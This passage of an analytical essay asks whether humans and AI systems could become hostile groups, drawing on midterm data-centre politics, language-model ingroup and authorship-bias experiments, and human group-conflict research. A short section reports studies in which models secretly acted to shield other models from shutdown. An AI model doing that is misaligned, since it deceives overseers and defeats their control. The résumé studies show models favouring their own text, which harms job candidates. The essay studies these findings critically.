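- Gage reports that two groups opposed to AI-industry money had a record of "11 for 11" against the candidates they targeted. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so only ten candidates lost. Nine of them were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing.
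- Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records as AI "boosters". This means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were boosters too. Among defeated Republican senators the figure was two out of five, which Newsweek gives as 60 per cent but is actually 40.

AI companies and their investors were on both sides of the campaign. According to Gage, the Leading the Future network, which opposes state regulation, got much of its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Campaign groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million in all, including $44.4 million by groups that favour stricter rules or oppose the industry's influence. Some of the winners had support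 from an AI company, although Kleinman wrote that voters had rebuked candidates who took money from Silicon Valley.

Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races it entered in the general election. Its most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican senator Darline Graham (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centres than about the cost of living. A local organiser in Texas explained the Democrats' success there in similar terms, saying that rural voters understood that the people closing their schools were also giving billions to data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). These voters' quarrel with politicians and companies was about money,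 and it could have arisen over a different project, such as a football stadium.

### The dispute over AI sentience

Besides fighting over data centres, people may increasingly disagree about whether AI systems can feel and, if they can, whether they should have rights. In 2024 the philosopher Jonathan Birch warned of "social ruptures" between people who believe that AI systems are sentient and people who do not. Believers would accuse sceptics of cruelty and be called deluded in return. The psychologist Lucius Caviola has also warned of a period of disagreement and even conflict, because people may grow attached to AI companions while experts still cannot tell whether the companions feel anything.

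A conflict between people over AI would be easier to recognise as affective polarization than dislike of AI itself, because both sides would be human and have moral reasons to despise each other. It could happen even if no AI system ever felt anything.

Surveys suggest that opinion has not yet split neatly into two sides. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, about one in five Americans thought that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites the institute's 2023 research as finding that 85 per cent thought AI systems should remain subservient to humans. The last two shares total 123 per cent, so a fair number of people seem to support legal rights for sentient AI while also wanting AI systems to remain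 subservient.

The 2023 survey also found that 69 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. People could support such a ban to protect humans from AI or to prevent AI from suffering. The two groups could therefore be allies, at least until a company builds an AI that many people believe is sentient. They might then want opposite things done with it.

The dispute would become more dangerous if it lined up with other divisions, as Mason argues party loyalty has in the United States. If most believers in AI sentience came to belong to one party, people could guess a stranger's view of AI from her vote and dislike her for both.

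### Where the line runs now

In Annenberg's summer survey, people who use AI and people who do not disagreed about how AI would affect the country but mostly agreed on what to do about it. Heavy users in the table are those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

| View | Did not use AI in the past month | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country will be positive | 9% | 29% |
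| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 54% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% |

Heavy users are evidently not a pro-AI bloc, and neither are young people. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June, for the first time, most Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI.

Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five AI topics and found that the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican voters are much less keen on data centres than their representatives are. Only 19 per cent support new ones in their own area, while 54 per cent oppose them.

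The main division over AI in the United States is between a wary public and a smaller group of companies, investors and politicians who want to build AI quickly with few restrictions. The wary public includes most heavy users of AI and many voters in both parties, but the division is starting to follow party lines, especially over data centres. The two sides disagree about who should control AI and who should pay for it, and hardly anyone on either side is campaigning on behalf of AI systems.

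## Do AI systems treat humans as an outgroup?

To find out whether AI systems treat humans as an outgroup, researchers have studied what language models write and whom they favour. Some have used methods taken directly from the psychology of human groups.

### How models complete "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". They collected 2,000 sentences from each model and used another AI system to classify them as positive, neutral or negative. They counted a model as showing ingroup favouritism if its "We are" sentences were more often positive, and outgroup hostility if its "They are" sentences were more often negative.

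The main results come from the 56 models that could simply continue from those two words. Of these, 52 showed favouritism and 50 showed hostility. Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher after "They are". For example, if 40 per cent of "They are" sentences were positive, 56 per cent of "We are" sentences would be.

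Hu and colleagues then applied the same test to human-written web text of the kind developers use to train language models. The odds differed by 68 per cent for positive sentences and 70 per cent for negative ones. Of the 56 models, 44 were statistically indistinguishable from this human average on favouritism and 42 on hostility. The gaps were generally smaller in models that had been further trained to follow instructions or suit users' preferences, as almost all commercial chatbots are.

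"Hostility" is a strong word for what the test measures. A negative sentence about "them" may just be a complaint about a late delivery, and one of the negative "We are" sentences was an apology for an inconvenience.

The results also don't show that the models identify as AI systems. In one of the paper's examples, "we" refers to "a group of talented young people", and none of the examples clearly uses "we" for a group of machines. The models seem to have learned how people write about their own groups and other groups.

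A second experiment supports this explanation. Hu and colleagues gave several older models extra training on social media posts by American Republicans or Democrats. The odds gap rose from 86 to 361 per cent for positive sentences and from 83 to 550 per cent for negative ones. GPT-2, a small model, wrote of "the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican posts, and described some people as "just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic posts. When the researchers removed positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" from the posts before training, GPT-2 ended up about as biased as it had been before the extra training, or less biased.

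The pattern also appears in Chinese. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese models with Mandarin prompts. The version published in 2026 reports similar differences between sentences about "us" and "them". Training models to follow instructions often reduced the difference in sentiment, but had less effect on the difference in abusive language.

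### Dividing points between two groups

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated Tajfel's minimal group experiment with 64 AI agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In one version, the researchers randomly split the agents into two equal groups. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human.

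Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns from a matrix with two rows, much as the boys in Tajfel's experiments did. Column 7 gave both recipients the same number of points. When the recipients came from different groups, lower-numbered columns gave more to the agent's own group and less to the other. The researchers used three matrices, which differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained.

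The table shows the average column that agents chose. The table's last column gives a range because the researchers used three different methods to make agents doubt that the humans were real.

| Other group's loss for each point gained | Other group was AI agents | Other group was "human" | "Human", but agents had reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 to 6.53 |
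| One point | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 to 6.38 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 to 6.16 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages stayed close to 7. A group label was therefore enough to make AI agents favour their own group, even when the other group lost more than their own group gained. The bias was strongest in a matrix where favouritism raised the recipients' combined points. Column 1 gave them 19 and −14 points, a total of 5, while the equal column gave them −2 each, a total of −4.

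The bias disappeared when agents believed the other group was human. It returned when the researchers planted the idea that these humans were simulated, though in some cases the agents' choices moved by less than one column.

Wang and colleagues think the model has learned from its training both the human habit of favouring one's own group and a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when the model believes it is dealing with a human. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment had no comparison group with some other description, such as teachers or pensioners, so it can't rule out that any description more meaningful than "Group B" would have made the agents fairer.

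Despite the paper's title, the experiment gives little reason to think that the agents saw AI systems as "us". Their instructions told them that they were pupils at a boarding school, and one agent explained an extreme choice as support for "my classmate". They were playing human children in a famous psychology experiment, which the model had probably encountered many times in its training text. The instructions also said that each agent's own outcome depended on what others gave it, and Yamagishi's theory predicts favouritism under that condition.

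Once the agents doubted that the other group was human, its members were, to the agents, simulated recipients with a different label. Favouring Group A over them is therefore a bias against another group in the experiment, but not necessarily against humans. This is still a danger to people, because an agent that mistakes a person for a simulation may treat that person less fairly.

### Do models prefer text written by AI?

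If AI systems favoured their own kind, they might choose AI-written text over human-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this with products from an online shop, scientific papers and films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, read two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, and chose which to recommend. The researchers did not tell the models who had written each description, and they showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

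The AI-written descriptions could have been better, so the researchers also asked 13 research assistants to choose without knowing who or what had written each one. They counted a preference as bias only to the extent that models chose the AI version more often than people did.

| Item | AI writer | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
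| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap was very large for products and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. Only six people judged each kind of item, so the human percentages are rough, but the small sample is very unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a similar preference in hiring, where it could keep people from getting jobs. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI became widespread and had language models write new versions of the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same candidate, again without being told who wrote them.

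The researchers scored each model by subtracting the percentage of times it chose the human summary from the percentage of times it chose its own. Eight of the nine models scored between 26 and 98. A score of 98 means a model chose its own summary 99 times out of 100. When the researchers adjusted for writing quality, the larger models still scored between 67 and 82. Three models also tended to choose their own summaries when human judges had thought the human one was better.

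A model can disadvantage people without being hostile to them. In a simulation of hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own.

### A preference for a style or for a kind?

The models in these experiments saw only text, so they may have been responding to how it was written rather than to who or what wrote it. A reader who likes short sentences will favour authors who write them, without feeling any loyalty to them. Laurito and colleagues argue that such a preference can still amount to discrimination, because a model that treats AI-like prose as a sign of a better product puts human sellers at a disadvantage. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) defends "identity" as a useful way of thinking about the experiment,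 but accepts that the results could also be described as a reaction to AI style.

Human writing may also contain clues to the writer's class, race or nationality. Laurito and colleagues point out that a model could be penalising those clues, in which case what looks like a bias against humans would partly be familiar biases against particular groups of humans.

Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. Familiar patterns could make the text both easier to recognise and more attractive, so this correlation doesn't show that a model favours text because the text is its own. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17 to 63 per cent, either by telling models to ignore a summary's origin and concentrate on its content or by combining their votes with those of smaller models. A model that concentrates on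 content should also pay less attention to style, so the effect of the instruction doesn't show whether the bias came from the text's origin or its familiar style.

A better test keeps the text the same and changes only the name of its author. Haverals and Martin (2025) did this in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using *Exercises in Style*, a French book by Raymond Queneau that retells one trivial story in 99 ways. They chose 30 of these versions, in English translation, and had GPT-4 write its own story in each style. Then 556 people and 13 language models judged which of the two texts better matched the style. Some saw the texts without author labels, some with correct labels, and some with the labels swapped.

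| Who chose | AI text chosen, no labels | AI text chosen, correct labels | AI text chosen, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Both people and models favoured texts labelled as human. Swapping the labels raised the AI text's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. All 13 models showed this bias more strongly than people did on average. If the models had favoured AI systems as a group, they should have preferred texts labelled as AI.

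Queneau's fame could explain part of the difference, but Haverals and Martin found similar results when the labels read "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they compared "an award-winning AI" with "a human". In a larger experiment, 14 models judged stories written by all 14, and swapping the labels raised the AI texts' share by 25.8 points.

The models also changed their standards to suit the label. One exercise banned the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models chose this version 29 per cent of the time when it was correctly labelled as AI-written and 64 per cent when it was labelled as human-written. People's choices moved the other way, from 39 to 18 per cent, although only about 30 people saw it under each label. In a Cockney exercise, one model praised the human translator's phonetic spelling under the correct label, while another called her text "nearly incomprehensible"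 when it was labelled as AI-written.

Haverals and Martin suggest that models have absorbed people's prejudice against machine-made art, both from their training text and from the human preferences that developers use to refine them. Another possible explanation comes from Tajfel and Turner's observation that low-status groups often look up to higher-status ones, but it works only if the models already identify as AI systems. Haverals and Martin's explanation is simpler because it doesn't require this, and it also fits what Hu and colleagues found.

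These results are compatible with the experiments on products and résumés. Without labels, the 13 models had no overall preference between Queneau and GPT-4, so their preference for AI-written prose may depend on the task. A model can favour the style of AI-written sales pitches and still rate a story lower when it is labelled as AI-written. An employer's model might likewise favour unlabelled AI-written résumés but penalise those labelled as AI-written. Most of the models in these experiments are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may respond differently to both style and labels.

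### Protecting other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) reported that language models sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown, although nobody had asked them to. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn (2026) that the researchers did not really know why this happened. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn lists their possible explanations, which include a genuine motive to preserve other models, role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm. The behavior could therefore look like solidarity among AI systems but have another cause.

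A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested whether models protect other AIs out of solidarity by replacing the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose a job. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the AI and the human. The replication concludes that the behaviour does not seem to reflect loyalty to AI systems in particular. Each comparison used a limited number of trials, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But in both studies, models protected a colleague more when the two had worked well together, so past cooperation seems to matter more than whether the colleague is also an AI.

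### Who would "we" be?

A person's groups range from a family to a nation to humanity, but she knows which body is hers. It is less obvious where an AI system's "us" would begin. The smallest candidate is the instance, a single running copy of a model, such as the one handling a particular conversation. The next is the model, including thousands of copies running at once. A wider "us" could include every model from the same developer, and the widest would include all AI systems.

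Copies of a model evidently don't side with each other automatically. All 64 agents in Wang's experiment ran on the same model, yet they favoured Group A over Group B or the reverse because the researchers had labelled them that way. The agents weren't told in their instructions that they were copies of one another, and they might have behaved differently had they known. Bostrom and Shulman's argument that copies would cooperate also rests on shared goals, whereas the labels gave these agents different people to support.

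The evidence that AI models favour their own output is mixed. Xu and colleagues had three large models choose between their own résumé summaries and each other's. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to both other models'. GPT-4o preferred its own to Llama 3.3's, but preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own by 39 points. Llama 3.3 had little preference either way. After the researchers adjusted for quality, only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own summaries, and by much less (12 to 15.5 points). When they used human judgements of quality instead, none of the three models showed a statistically significant bias towards its own summaries.

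Haverals and Martin note that research on models as judges has also found favouritism towards text from the same family of models. This could mean that models are beginning to identify with others from the same developer, but those models are also likely to write alike because they often share training methods and data. The evidence on whether models favour AI systems as a whole is mixed, since they often choose AI-written text when they don't know its source and reject it when they do.

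A language model might instead count itself among its users, which would give it something like a common ingroup identity with them. Language models learn the word "we" from people, and many of the groups they write about as "we" are human. Such an identity may be only a habit of speech, and a new instruction can change it, just as the agents that identified as schoolchildren did so because the researchers told them to.

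To find out which authors a model treats as its ingroup, researchers could show it the same piece of work attributed to another copy of the model, a different model from the same developer, a competitor's model or a person. The model would then divide money or points between the supposed authors. Giving more to every AI author than to the person would be better evidence of an AI ingroup than a preference for unlabelled prose. Adding an author not identified as AI or human would show whether the model was favouring AI systems or penalising humans.

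## Can making an identity salient create a hostile bloc?

Most group differences never become political conflicts. Left-handed people share a name and a trait, but they have no reason to fight right-handed people for power. Other differences, such as religion in Northern Ireland, have divided whole societies. If salience were enough to turn a difference into hostility, constantly reminding people that they are human might set them against AI systems. It is hard to test whether salience alone is enough, because the events that make an identity salient usually also give people something to fight over.

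### Rivals at a summer camp

In 1954, Sherif and his colleagues ran a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma for 22 boys (Simply Psychology, *Robbers Cave Experiment*). Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) explain in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that they chose well-adjusted boys from similar middle-class families, none of whom knew each other. This made it hard to blame any hostility on old quarrels, unhappy childhoods or differences of class and religion. The boys did not know the camp was an experiment, and the researchers watching them posed as senior counsellors.

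At first the staff kept the boys in two separate groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and gave each group tasks that needed teamwork. Each group developed leaders, rules, and places that it regarded as "ours". As soon as the groups learned of each other, before they had met, both were eager to compete. Sherif and his colleagues thought that the boys had brought this eagerness with them from the society they grew up in. Forming groups had produced loyalty and eagerness to compete, but not yet hostility.

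The staff then arranged a series of contests that only one group could win. The boys began to insult and attack the other group, and came to see its members as villains. They overestimated their own group's performance and underestimated the other group's. They also became more loyal to their own group. When the staff took them to a crowded public beach, the boys paid almost no attention to anyone outside their group. One group replaced its leader because he was not doing enough in the contests.

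Next, the researchers brought the groups together for pleasant activities, such as meals, a film and fireworks, but the boys used these occasions to exchange more insults. Relations improved when the researchers gave them a series of problems that both groups wanted to solve but neither could solve alone, such as restoring the camp's water supply. Sherif called these superordinate goals. The boys went back to quarrelling after the first few, but over the whole series they made friends across the groups and largely gave up their unflattering stereotypes.

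Sherif and colleagues concluded that relations between groups depend most on whether the groups need each other or can succeed only at each other's expense, a view psychologists call realistic conflict theory. The researchers had also considered uniting the boys against a common enemy, but rejected the idea because it would only create conflict on a larger scale. A campaign that united humans against AI systems would have the same drawback.

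The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of competition, because Sherif had no comparison camp in which two groups met without competing. He therefore could not rule out that the boys would have quarrelled anyway. The psychologist Michael Billig objected in 1976 that the researchers were themselves a third group, and the most powerful one, since they decided when the boys competed and when they cooperated.

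An earlier camp is a bigger problem for the theory. Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* lists three camps, held in 1949, 1953 and 1954. In 1953, at Middle Grove in New York, the Panthers and the Pythons also competed for prizes but never became enemies. The psychologist Gina Perry, who interviewed some of the boys for her book *The Lost Boys* (2018), found that they had made friends before the staff divided them and suspected the staff of trying to provoke a fight. Friendship cannot be the whole explanation, because the boys in 1949 had also mixed first and still became rivals. The 1953 camp shows that a group name, an opposing group and a prize only one side can win do not always make people hostile.

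### Allies in Zambia, rivals in Malawi

Colonial administrators drew the border between Zambia and Malawi through the lands of two peoples, the Chewas and the Tumbukas, with little regard for either. The political scientist Daniel Posner used the border as a natural experiment in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004). He found that the cultural differences between the two peoples were the same on both sides, but that they were political allies in Zambia and adversaries in Malawi.

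Posner interviewed people in villages close to the border. He asked, among other things, whether they would vote for a presidential candidate from the other group and whether they would marry one of its members. Villagers in Malawi were much more likely to say no to both. A few miles away in Zambia, people with the same languages and customs were mostly willing to do either.

He explains the difference by the size of each group relative to the country. Malawi is small enough that Chewas and Tumbukas are both large groups there, so a politician can build a serious bid for power on the votes of one of them. In Zambia both groups are small. A politician who appealed only to Chewas would lose, so Chewas and Tumbukas do better by uniting as easterners to compete with other regions.

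The two countries also differ in other ways. Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi for its first three decades, promoted the Chewa language and culture, and Tumbukas might have resented this however large the groups were. But a leader has more reason to favour a group large enough to help keep him in power, so Banda's policy may have resulted from the Chewas' numbers.

Posner argues that tribe became salient because politicians could use it, rather than people becoming rivals because something reminded them of their tribe. Groups with the same labels and history were hostile in one country but not in the other, so the labels alone cannot explain the hostility.

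People may not agree on what the groups are. According to MIT News, when Posner began his research in Zambia in 1993, many Zambians complained that Bemba speakers were running the government for their own benefit. The people they complained about did not describe themselves as Bemba speakers, but as members of smaller tribes such as the Bisa and the Lunda. Similarly, a person might complain about "the AIs" when the systems she has in mind have little in common and no sense of being a group.

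### How Britain divided into Leavers and Remainers

In 2016, Britain held a referendum on whether to leave the European Union, and 52 per cent of voters chose to leave. Leavers and Remainers became groups within months, whereas the Chewas and Tumbukas had existed for centuries before politicians made use of them. In *Divided by the Vote*, Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley (2020) used surveys and experiments to study how people felt about each other after the referendum.

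At the 2015 general election, fewer than 10 per cent of voters named the EU as one of the two most important issues facing the country. The words "Leave" and "Remain" came from the Electoral Commission, which wanted a clearer question than one answered "Yes" or "No". By September 2017, 37 per cent of people thought of themselves as Leavers and 38 per cent as Remainers. Together they made up 75 per cent, about the same as the share who identified with any political party (74 per cent).

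These identities could make people quite hostile. Hobolt and colleagues asked people to rate how well traits described each side, from 1 to 5. On average, Remainers gave their own side 3.9 for good traits, such as honesty, and 1.9 for bad ones, such as selfishness. They gave Leavers 2.4 for good traits and 3.6 for bad ones. Only about a third of Leavers and Remainers said they would be happy for their child to marry someone from the other side, although supporters of the two main parties were even less happy about a marriage across party lines.

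The new identities also affected other judgements. After allowing for party, Hobolt and colleagues found that Leavers in January 2018 rated the economy's performance over the past year 0.73 points higher on a 5-point scale than Remainers did. The gap between Conservative and Labour supporters was 0.58 points. In experiments with imaginary candidates, people's Brexit identities influenced whom they would choose to run the BBC.

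The two official labels may not have been enough to divide the country on their own, because the referendum also gave people a real stake. Only one side could win, and the result would affect immigration, trade and people's right to live and work abroad. The vote also followed existing social divisions, since Leavers tended to be older and to have fewer qualifications. The identities remained stable until at least September 2019, but throughout that time Britain had not yet left and politicians were still fighting over whether and how it should.

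Two comparisons suggest that salience was not enough. In 2005, people could already disagree about the EU, but no vote on membership was coming. In a survey that year, only 15 per cent of people accepted the label "Eurosceptic" when offered it, and only about 3 per cent both accepted it and felt they had a lot more in common with other Eurosceptics. Britain's 2011 referendum on changing how it elects its parliament also had two official sides and a campaign, but hardly anyone has gone on thinking of themselves as a "Yes" or a "No". Most voters probably thought that much less depended on the result.

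### An attempt to politicise AI

The referendum changed salience and stakes at the same time. An experimenter can raise the salience of an issue without changing the stakes, and Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) did this with AI in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They registered their plans in advance and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

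Most participants read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician said that AI and automation would create jobs, and promised to promote them. In the pessimistic version, the politician said that they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician said that the future was uncertain and promised to do both. A control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each of which matched one of the statements.

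In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's potential to mobilise, although the paper's subtitle says more generally that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". Tiredness or annoyance may partly explain even this reduction. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and more than 40 per cent made at least one mistake, so some may have been too tired or annoyed to bother with a petition. But people who read the pessimistic statement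 had to answer questions too, and their potential to mobilise did not fall. Tiredness therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless the pessimistic statement motivated people enough to make up for it.

The statements also moved people towards the middle. The optimistic statement made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement made them less willing to sign the optimistic one. Only about 3 per cent of the sample went on to sign a petition on the website, and just over half of them chose the balanced one. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again around two months later, the statements no longer affected their views on policy.

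Some groups did become more polarized, including people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI and people who were neither working nor studying. One would expect this if a message divides people mainly when they have something to lose. But Battiston and colleagues compared many groups, so some differences like these will appear by chance.

The experiment was a weak test of whether politics can create hostile camps, because one invented politician made one speech and no rival party took the opposite view. Before the Brexit referendum, by contrast, people heard for months from two campaigns that attacked each other. Battiston and colleagues also cite research in which promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was AI or automation than when it was immigration or moving jobs abroad, so people may be easier to mobilise against other people than against machines.

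Battiston and colleagues thought their results helped to explain why politicians hesitated to campaign on AI. Eight months after they published the paper, AI was an issue in the American midterm elections. This contradicts their findings less than it might seem to, because the campaigns that did well were mostly critical of AI companies and data centres, and their pessimistic statement was the only one that did not put people off signing. Unlike a speech about the future of work, a data centre also gives local people a particular site to fight over and a company to blame.

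### Why overlapping memberships weaken blocs

Leavers and Remainers disliked each other about as much as supporters of opposing parties did, but they never became two political blocs because Brexit identities cut across party identities. In January 2018, only 35 per cent of Leavers supported the Conservatives and only 36 per cent of Remainers supported Labour. Both main parties had promised at the 2017 election to take Britain out of the EU, so neither represented Remainers who still wanted to stay in.

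Suppose two rival firms employ 50 humans and 50 AI systems between them. If one firm employs only humans and the other only AI systems, a human worker has 49 human colleagues and 50 AI competitors, and every quarrel between the firms is also a quarrel between humans and AI systems. If each firm instead employs 25 of each, she has 24 human and 25 AI colleagues, and 25 human and 25 AI competitors. The number who differ from her in both firm and species falls from 50 to 25.

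Group memberships that cut across the divide between humans and machines weaken hostile blocs. If half of a worker's firm is machines, she can't harm all machines without harming half of her own firm. A worker on the losing side of one dispute may also be on the winning side of the next. She finds it harder to stereotype the other group, too, because its members are not all alike. *Narcissism and Affective Polarization* makes a similar point about parties, that people generalise about the other side more easily when their political and social identities all align.

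Cross-cutting identities make it harder to turn dislike into a lasting coalition, because the people who share the dislike disagree about too much else. They do not prevent the dislike itself, as Brexit showed. They can also disappear through sorting, as Mason thinks many have in the United States.

### How dislike can divide people who agree

Once two groups dislike each other, they can divide over new issues. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) notes that people may take a position simply to oppose the other side, and gives masks and vaccination as examples of choices that became partisan this way. Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025) modeled this process mathematically in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*.

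Everyone in the model belongs permanently to one of two groups and makes a choice, 0 or 1, which can change. People copy their own group and do the opposite of the other. The strength of the wish to copy is α ("in-group love") and the strength of the wish to oppose is β ("out-group hate"). A third number, δ, is inertia, or how much pressure a person needs before changing. At each step, one person chosen at random looks at her contacts and works out a score:

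score = α × (own group's margin for choice 1) − β × (other group's margin for choice 1)

A group's margin is the number of her contacts in that group who choose 1 minus the number who choose 0, all divided by her total number of contacts. She picks 1 if the score is above δ, picks 0 if it is below −δ, and otherwise keeps her current choice.

Suppose a town of 100 people has a large party with 65 supporters and a small one with 35, and everyone knows what everyone else thinks. Each person either opposes a new data centre (choice 1) or accepts it (choice 0). At first, 80 per cent of each party opposes it. In the large party, 52 people oppose it and 13 accept it, a margin of 0.39 of the town's population. In the small party, 28 oppose it and 7 accept it, a margin of 0.21. Let α be 0.8, β be 0.7 and δ be 0.

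- A supporter of the large party scores 0.8 × 0.39 − 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.165, so she opposes the data centre.
- A supporter of the small party scores 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.7 × 0.39 = −0.105, so she accepts it.

In the end, everyone in the large party opposes the data centre and everyone in the small party accepts it, although most people in both parties started out against it. Supporters of the small party care more about agreeing with a friend than about disagreeing with an opponent, but they have so many more opponents that their overall wish to disagree is stronger.

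*Dynamics of Affective Polarization* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, uses the same values of α and β and the same group sizes in one of its examples. If both groups start with the same majority opinion and there is no inertia, the outcome depends on how α/β compares with q, the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller. In the town, q is 65/35, or 1.86.

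| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| α is more than q times β | Consensus, with everyone adopting the choice that was more popular at the start |
| Neither is more than q times the other | A party-line split, with the larger group adopting the popular choice and the smaller group the other |
| β is more than q times α | Each group splits evenly between the two choices |

In the town, α/β is 1.14, which is less than 1.86, so the parties split. The even split in the last row is unstable. If a few people in one group change their minds, the groups soon divide along party lines.

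The two parties can also come close to agreeing and then split. If 90 per cent of the small party and 70 per cent of the large one oppose the data centre at the start, opposition at first rises in both. But once opposition in the large party reaches about 76 per cent, supporters of the small party start to accept the data centre, and eventually all of them do.

In the model, contact between the groups can divide them. If people in the town see 70 per cent of their own party and 30 per cent of the other, α is multiplied by 0.7 and β by 0.3, so the ratio rises to 0.56/0.21, or 2.67. Because this is more than 1.86, everyone ends up opposing the data centre. Adding contacts between the parties would bring the split back. But the model assumes that people dislike their opponents just as much after meeting them, whereas research on human groups has generally found that contact reduces prejudice.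 If contact lowers β enough, it will bring the parties together.

Nettasinghe and colleagues also ran the model on maps of friendships from two social networks, Facebook and Brightkite, and got results close to what their theory predicts. They assigned people to groups at random and simulated their choices, so this shows that the mathematics works on realistic networks but doesn't test whether real people behave as the model assumes.

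Hostility is an assumption of the model, and this is the model's most important feature for the question of whether a label can create hostility. If β is zero and both groups start with the same majority opinion, they always reach consensus, however loyal people are to their own group. If β is zero and the groups start with opposite majorities, each settles on its own view, and they disagree completely without any hatred. Humans and AI systems with different interests could likewise end up on opposite sides of an issue, and an observer could not tell from the split alone whether they disliked each other.

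The model also assumes that both groups want to oppose each other. But the language models in the authorship experiments did nearly the opposite, preferring the same text when they thought a human had written it.

### Which conditions hold for humans and AI systems?

In the groups that became hostile at Robbers Cave, in Malawi and in Britain, people knew which side they were on, and one side could gain at the other's expense. Members of each side could act together, and someone could gain influence by leading them. In Zambia, Chewas and Tumbukas knew which group they belonged to but had little to gain by opposing each other.

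People know that they are human and have a name for the other side, but it is less clear that AI systems see themselves as a side.

Humans and AI systems do not yet compete for much. When a company replaces a worker with a language model, the money it saves goes to its owners or customers, so the worker's conflict of interest is with other people rather than with the model. This would change if AI systems could own property or vote, because they could then gain at humans' expense.

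Neither humans nor AI systems act as a single group. Humans disagree about AI, and no organisation represents them all. AI systems might coordinate more easily, particularly if they were copies with the same goals, but developers and users currently give them many different tasks, some of which conflict. One copy of a model may be helping a trade union prepare for pay talks while another helps the employer. These working relationships cut across the division between humans and machines, much as the mixed teams did in Fraune's experiments.

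Politicians can already gain from opposing AI companies, but Posner's reasoning suggests that they have little use for a bloc of humans. Chewas are too small a group to win power in Zambia, while humans are too large a group to be useful because they are the whole electorate. A politician who appeals to people as humans does not separate her voters from her rival's, and her rival is human too. If AI systems could vote and were numerous enough to decide elections, she could try to unite human voters against them, and her rival could try to win by courting the AI systems.
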